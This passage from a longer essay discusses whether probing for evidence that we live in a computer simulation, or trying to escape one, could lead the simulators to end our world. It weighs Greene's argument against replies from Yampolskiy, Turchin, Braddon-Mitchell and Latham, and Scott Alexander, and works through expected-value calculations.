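Another objection is that all technology adds computing load, as do population growth and the exploration of other planets, so if the load is dangerous, perhaps we should stop those too. Greene accepts that they may carry some risk, but thinks ancestor simulations are worse. Even an enormous computer proving theorems needs a limited amount of computing power, which the simulators could in principle predict, whereas simulations that build further simulations could multiply without end. Our matter can only compute so much, which weakens this contrast, but nesting could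 still use up the simulators' computing power much faster than ordinary growth. The blogger Scott Alexander dismisses the danger of probes in Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), but considers the computing load a more serious concern.

Our simulators might also be less afraid of termination than we are, or less rational, and so have run simulations where we would refrain. Greene answers that this gives us no extra reason to build simulations. If anything, it strengthens the case against building them, because refraining would no longer reassure us that we were unsimulated. But it also weakens his other conclusion, that refraining is evidence of being in base reality. If there are 1,000 simulated civilizations for every unsimulated one, and only one in a hundred of the simulated civilizations decides against building simulations, there are still ten simulated civilizations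 that refrain for each unsimulated civilization, whether or not the unsimulated one refrains. Greene's inference works for Margaret because she and the original think almost exactly alike, and we can't assume that we and our simulators do.

Finally, termination might be less bad for us than for Margaret, because the simulators might feel morally obliged to move us to a paradise when they ended our world. Greene replies that people's moral beliefs already differ so widely that we cannot predict those of posthumans, and he compares the paradise idea to speculative theology. His own prediction that simulators would terminate us is also speculative, but it has some basis in how programmers behave now.

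### Probes

Greene argues that a probe could end our world by spoiling the simulators' research, regardless of how much computing load it adds. Suppose that the simulators are studying how world wars affect political systems, and that a probe such as the proposed cosmic-ray test shows us that we are simulated. If this discovery changed the course of our history, that history would no longer show what would have happened in an unsimulated world, and the simulators might have no further use for it. In the *New York Times* article *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Greene (2019) compares this to a drug trial that researchers have to cancel because the patients have found out who is getting the placebo, which makes the trial pointless. Unlike the patients in a cancelled drug trial, we would not survive the end of the simulation.

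Greene allows that one kind of research simulation would survive, the kind designed to study how people react when they learn they are simulated. He adds that simulators who wanted entertainment might also be more tolerant. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Andrew Latham have since questioned whether the discovery would change history much.

Greene applies his argument to observations and explicitly exempts philosophical theorizing. People in base reality would also wonder whether they were simulated, and would come up with the same arguments. Reading Bostrom and becoming fairly sure that we are simulated therefore does not make our history diverge from theirs. Greene argues that a positive result from a probe would make it diverge, because such a result could happen only in a simulation. He reasons that any anomaly would be either a real feature of a simulated world or an illusion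 produced by its program, and that we would be simulated in both cases. But he leaves out a third possibility, that the anomaly is a real feature of base reality, as a cubic pattern in cosmic rays could be.

A negative result would tell us very little, because simulators could program almost any pattern of observations. Greene compares using a probe to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. You get only weak evidence that the gun is empty if it doesn't fire, and you die if it proves to be loaded. Testing the gun this way would be irrational unless a negative result were extremely valuable. He also imagines a proposed experiment at the Large Hadron Collider that would probably find nothing interesting but might annihilate the universe if it succeeded. He thinks nobody would be justified in running it, and that simulation probes seem more acceptable only because they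 sound like science fiction. However, the roulette comparison overstates the danger, because a bullet in the head is usually fatal, while a positive result would be fatal only if the simulators then decided to end our world.

### The expected value of a probe

Greene does not give a formula for the expected value of a probe. The following reconstruction is not his, but it shows what his conclusion depends on. Let *s* be the chance that we are simulated, *d* the chance that the probe detects this if we are, and *t* the chance that the simulators end our world after a detection. Let *b* be the value of a negative result, *K* the value of knowing that we are simulated, and *L* the loss if our world ends. Assuming that the probe never gives a false alarm, its expected value is

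(1 − *sd*)*b* + *sd*[(1 − *t*)*K* − *tL*].

Greene treats *b* as negligible. If it is exactly zero, *s* and *d* affect the size of the result but not whether it is positive or negative. So if a probe is not worth running, lowering its chance of finding anything does not change that. The sign depends on how *t* compares with the ratio of *K* to *L*. If the end of the world is 1,000 times as bad as the knowledge is good, the probe is worth running only when *t* is below about one in a thousand. With *t* at 0.01, the part in square brackets is about −9*K*, and with *t* at 0.0001 it is about +0.9*K*. Greene argues that termination is a real possibility but does not estimate *t*, so his argument does not show whether the probe is worth running.

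A small positive *b* can reverse the conclusion when a detection is very unlikely. Suppose *sd* is one in a million, *t* is 0.01 and *L* is still 1,000*K*. The possibility of detection then lowers the expected value by only about nine millionths of *K*, so the probe is worth running if a negative result is worth even a ten-thousandth of *K*. A negative result could well be worth that much, since a precise map of where cosmic rays come from would be useful to astronomers whether or not we live in a simulation.

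This depends on *L* not being too large, and the end of the world may be much more than 1,000 times as bad as the knowledge is good. If *L* is a billion times *K* and the other figures stay the same, the expected loss is about ten times *K*, far more than a negative result could plausibly be worth. But the chance that the probe ends the world, *sdt*, is only one in a hundred million, a thousandth of the 0.001 per cent that Greene mentions for the collider. A scientist could reasonably call that extremely small and go ahead under the scientific-conduct premise, even though the expected value is negative.

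The simulators might also reward us for finding out, which would add another gain inside the square brackets. Greene accepts that this could in principle justify a probe, but says he knows of nobody who has seriously defended probes on these grounds.

### Pascal's Wager

The most common objection Greene meets is that his argument resembles Pascal's Wager, which holds that you should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. Critics of the Wager question whether infinite value makes sense. They also point out that there might be a different God, or one who does not reward people for believing out of calculation. If any of these possibilities also offers an infinite reward, Pascal's calculation no longer favours his own bet.

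Greene replies that his argument needs only finite values. People who are certain that we are not simulated can assign the simulation hypothesis a probability of zero, but then they have no reason to run a probe. Everyone else can argue about the probabilities and values in the ordinary way. He thinks the objection about rival gods does not apply to his argument because it depends on infinite rewards.

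Greene is right that no single possibility automatically outweighs the others when all the values are finite. But rival possibilities still count, such as simulators ending worlds whose inhabitants never try to find out what they are living in. The way researchers use simulations today gives Greene some reason to think this is less likely than termination after a discovery. However, when a whole world could be lost, even a small error in comparing the two probabilities could change which choice is safer.

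## Yampolskiy's responses and the philosophers' reply

When writing about escape, Yampolskiy quotes Greene's scientific-conduct premise in a short passage on possible consequences, but he neither disputes it nor says whether his plan satisfies it. He does not seem to have answered Greene more fully anywhere else, so readers have to piece his position together from scattered remarks.

### Shutdown as a danger and as a reason to leave

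Yampolskiy accepts that escaping, or even preparing to escape, might make the simulation malfunction or lead the simulators to shut it down. He says anyone who found a working exploit should treat it as hazardous information, meaning true information that could do harm if it spread. He also admits that he and Bostrom have put all of humanity at some risk, "however small it may be", by publishing their work. Elsewhere he suggests using quantum encryption to keep escape plans secret. But Bostrom notes in his FAQ that simulators would have easy access to the mental states of everyone inside, so they could read a plan before anyone encrypted it.

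Unprovoked shutdown is also one of his reasons for escaping, since people who had already reached base reality would survive it. This could be the start of an answer to Greene, although Yampolskiy does not develop it. Suppose that we are simulated. Let *g* be the chance that the simulators end our world unprovoked over some period, *e* the chance that an escape attempt gets everyone out first, and *r* the chance that the attempt provokes a shutdown. Without an attempt, our chance of survival is 1 − *g*. With one, it is *e* + (1 − *e* − *r*)(1 − *g*). The attempt therefore improves our chances only if

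*eg* > *r*(1 − *g*).

Escape has to be more than nine times as likely as a provoked shutdown if *g* is 10 per cent, but only more than a ninth as likely if *g* is 90 per cent.

In a 2019 paper, Turchin, Yampolskiy and two others expect the most probable kinds of simulation to end within tens to hundreds of years, which implies a high *g*. They reason partly that short simulations, which need fewer resources, should outnumber long ones. This is a guess about simulators' resources and goals. Even if it is right, nobody has an estimate of *e* or *r*, and Yampolskiy thinks that finding a way out is unlikely.

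Escape would also protect us less if simulations are nested, because stopping one simulation stops everything running inside it. Suppose there are ten levels of simulation above base reality, ours being the innermost, that time runs at the same speed in all of them, and that each has a 1 per cent chance per century of being stopped. Our world would have about a 9.6 per cent chance of ending in a given century. Escaping one level up would reduce this only to about 8.6 per cent.

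Yampolskiy suggests that triggering a shutdown might, from some perspectives, be the ultimate form of escape. That could be true only for people who exist outside the simulation and are immersed in it. People who are themselves software would stop running, unless the simulators chose to save them. Yampolskiy adds that surviving a shutdown may be possible, but he doesn't address the question in his paper.

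### What the 2019 paper expects to end a simulation

Turchin and colleagues list ten ways in which a simulation might end, roughly from most to least probable. Overloading the simulators' computers is first, followed by simulations that have served their purpose once a superintelligent AI appears, simulations of global catastrophes, and an accumulation of glitches or viruses. Awareness of being simulated is only fifth. The list also includes accidents, such as a power cut in the simulators' world, and unknown thresholds that we might cross without warning.

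The four authors draw almost the same line as Greene on awareness. They think philosophizing about simulations is probably inevitable in any realistic version of the twenty-first century, so it would not be enough to cause a shutdown. Undeniable glitches could cause one, because they would destroy the illusion of reality. But they consider this much less likely than an overload, since simulators could remove glitches over many runs, or rewind and correct them.

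Their evidence for an overload is thin. They mention that the Bitcoin network was performing about 10²³ operations per second in 2019, which a simulator could not easily approximate. Bostrom's planet-sized computer could perform 10¹⁹ times as many. Bitcoin would burden only simulators who had far less computing power than that or had set aside very little of it for us.

The second item on the list is a problem for Yampolskiy's later paper, where he hopes that a superintelligent AI will find a way out that we would miss. According to the 2019 paper, such an AI would probably start running simulations of its own, and the demand for computing power would grow so fast that the simulators would shut everything down soon afterwards. The risk of shutdown would therefore be highest just when the AI became able to help.

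### Does our survival show anything?

Yampolskiy's main reassurance is that the world has not ended, even though numerous papers have argued that we are simulated and he has published his own on how to escape. He wonders whether a shutdown would happen only if most people became convinced that they are simulated, or whether nobody is watching.

None of this counts against Greene's argument about probes. Like Bostrom, Greene exempted philosophical theorizing, and he predicted only what would happen after a probe succeeds, which no probe has yet done.

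Our survival might still support the more modest claim that talking about simulations is safe. Turchin and colleagues treat about 20 years of open discussion as evidence that the simulators tolerate it, but warn that this evidence may be weak. Even if simulators had shut down most of the worlds that discussed the subject, only people in the remaining worlds would be left to ask whether discussing it is safe.

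In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described a similar effect for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and called it the anthropic shadow. No observer can find a disaster in their planet's recent past that would have prevented observers from existing. They argued that estimates based on the historical record will therefore tend to make such disasters look rarer than they are. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has since argued that this creates no such bias.

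The disagreement affects how much we can learn from having survived. Suppose that in 2003 you saw a 50 per cent chance that simulators tolerate talk of simulations and a 50 per cent chance that they end nine in ten of the worlds where it spreads. Survival is ten times as probable on the first view as on the second, so by ordinary updating you should now be about 91 per cent confident that they tolerate it. If survival is not evidence, because you could not have observed anything else, you should stay at 50 per cent.

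Ordinary updating seems right here. Bostrom's first readers were already alive when his paper appeared, and their world could have ended the next day. Someone who aims a gun at themselves, pulls the trigger ten times and lives has good evidence that it was not loaded, even though they would not have survived to notice if it had been.

However, Yampolskiy weakens even this evidence by conceding that the simulators may have shut our world down and restarted it with better security, or wiped our memories, and that we would not be able to tell. If simulators respond to dangerous talk in this way, we would observe exactly what we observe now. A restart would not be harmless either. A commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out that it would not help you much if the simulators reloaded from a time before you were born.

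### Braddon-Mitchell and Latham's case for probing

The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Andrew Latham offer a much fuller reply to Greene. They give a series of arguments that probes are safe, each meant to hold even if the earlier ones fail.

They first question Greene's assumption that simulators mostly want to know what could happen in base reality. If simulations are common enough for us to suspect that we are in one, there are probably several levels of them, and our simulators may well be simulated too. Simulators who suspected this would want to see what happens when people like them find out they are simulated, and might even end simulations in which that discovery looked unlikely.

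If there are *n* levels, counting base reality, and our world is equally likely to be on any of the *n* − 1 simulated ones, the chance that our simulators are in base reality is 1/(*n* − 1). That chance is 1 with two levels, 1/2 with three, and 1/9 with ten.

The equal weighting is questionable, because some levels may contain many more worlds than others. Let *m* be the average number of simulations that each simulated world runs, up to the last level. If we are equally likely to be in any simulated world, the chance that our simulators are in base reality is

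1 / (1 + *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ⁿ⁻²).

This equals Braddon-Mitchell and Latham's figure when *m* is 1. With three levels, the chance falls to one in eleven when *m* is 10, which helps their case, and rises to ten in eleven when *m* is 0.1. Bostrom gives a reason to expect a low *m*, because if simulators cap computing power, most simulated civilizations will never run simulations of their own.

Even simulators who are themselves simulated might not want the discovery made in our world. They could study it in some simulations and use the others to study something else. If ours were meant for studying the causes of a war, a successful probe might still ruin it.

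Braddon-Mitchell and Latham next argue that the discovery would change ordinary life very little. There would still be trees and clouds, and people would still have to deal with climate change, pandemics and war. A would-be social worker would have no new reason to become a physicist. People wouldn't necessarily stop thinking of themselves as free, either. Many already believe that an agent created the world, and one of the two philosophers has early data suggesting that believing other agents control the world has little effect on people's sense of free will.

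This is plausible for most people in the short run. But religious beliefs have often changed history, and Braddon-Mitchell and Latham admit it is hard to separate the effects of believing in a creator from those of the surrounding culture. Some people have reacted strongly to the mere possibility of being simulated. Yampolskiy mentions 2016 news reports of private efforts to fund research into breaking out. He also cites a 2019 talk by George Hotz, known for jailbreaking the iPhone, who wanted to redirect society's efforts into getting out. Proof that we are simulated might draw many more people to such efforts.

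If the discovery did change history a great deal, the two philosophers think that might interest the simulators too. Scientists in base reality could wrongly conclude from a faulty experiment that they were simulated. By watching our reaction to a real discovery, the simulators could learn how people in base reality would react to a false one. The two reactions might be alike at first, but the histories would probably diverge as other laboratories repeated the real result but not the faulty one.

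Finally, a successful probe might crash the software or disrupt the simulated laws of physics. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham reply that only terribly written software would fail this way, and that such software could fail at any time, even without a probe.

They conclude that probes would put us in danger only if all four arguments were mistaken. The danger may still be too great. Suppose each argument has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, and any one of them would remove the danger completely. The chance that all four fail is then 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. In the earlier example, where the end of the world was 1,000 times as bad as the knowledge was good, a probe with no other benefit was worth running only if the chance of termination after a detection was below 0.1 per cent. The true chance of termination could be lower than 0.16 per cent, since the simulators might spare us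 even if all four arguments fail. It could also be higher, because most of the arguments depend on similar guesses about what simulators want, so if one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham anticipate an appeal to precaution. They reply that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might be disastrous, cannot guide us here. Simulators might end worlds that make the discovery, but they might also end worlds that fail to make it, so the principle would require us both to refrain and to go ahead.

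This works against a principle based on bare possibilities, but not against an expected-value argument, which weighs rival dangers by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulators would end our world if we made the discovery, and a 1 in 100,000 chance if we never made it. Both dangers are possible, but making the discovery is 100 times as risky. To defend probing on these grounds, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham would need to show that the danger of never making the discovery is at least comparable to the danger of making it. They themselves say that such probabilities are hard to evaluate.

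In his 2019 reply to Greene on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander relies on the simulators' competence instead of their curiosity. He argues that simulators able to notice our discovery would also have read about the planned experiments in the *New York Times* and could fake the results. He adds that they have probably run thousands or millions of simulations, and that ours is unlikely to be the first whose inhabitants thought of such a test. This makes a successful probe less likely, but it doesn't address what would happen if one succeeded. Alexander also assumes that simulators would bother to deceive us when they could just start another run.

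### From probing to hacking

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham defend probes, but their defence does not easily extend to escape. They expect little to change if people discover that they live in a simulation, partly because people would have no reason to think they could reach the world outside. Physicists would have learned only that there is another layer beneath their theories. Yampolskiy aims to reach the outside world and even gain some control over it. A society that believed this was possible would have good reason to change its priorities.

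The reply about bad programming is weaker here too, because a hacker looks for a serious bug and tries to exploit it, while a probe might run into one by accident.

Escape would also threaten the simulators' own safety, giving them a motive for shutdown unrelated to research. Yampolskiy writes that simulated people abused by their simulators may have a right to fight back, take revenge and take over the simulators' reality. He acknowledges that the simulators could see an escape as a betrayal and punish us even for attempting it. Simulators studying containment might enjoy watching an attempt, but they would presumably want to stop it before it succeeded.

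The table applies Greene's reasoning to the main kinds of route in Yampolskiy's survey. The ranking is not Greene's own.

| Route | What would happen in base reality | Main danger if we are simulated | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk, including papers, prayers and monuments | The same thing | Little, unless simulators object to widespread belief | Lowest |
| Observation, including probes and the search for quantum glitches | No genuine discovery | A discovery spoils the research | Low until something turns up |
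| Contact with the simulators | Nobody answers | An answer changes history, or a message provokes them | Depends on the message |
| Overload and nesting | Only our own computers are strained | The simulators run short of computing power | High if it works |
| Breaking out | There is nowhere to go | The research is spoiled and the simulators are at risk | Highest |

The risk of contacting the simulators is hard to judge because they decide whether to answer. If they answer, they have presumably accepted the effect on our history. But some messages could make them hostile. For example, one proposal in Yampolskiy's survey is to threaten to torture the simulators in simulations of our own unless they release us, although he doubts we could carry out the threat.

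Scott Alexander's reply applies to hacking, because simulators who can fake the result of a probe can also repair a bug before anyone exploits it. Yampolskiy himself imagines an escape device that keeps breaking down. Such simulators would not need to shut us down, but only because our attempts to escape would always fail.

Bostrom agrees with Greene that we should probably not run an experiment that could give clear evidence either way, and he also thinks hacking is ill-advised. He compares it to trying to cause a nuclear explosion by smashing two rocks together, which is foolish because it cannot work and would be more foolish if it could. But an explosion would not help the person holding the rocks, whereas Yampolskiy hopes a successful escape might save people from a shutdown that was coming anyway.
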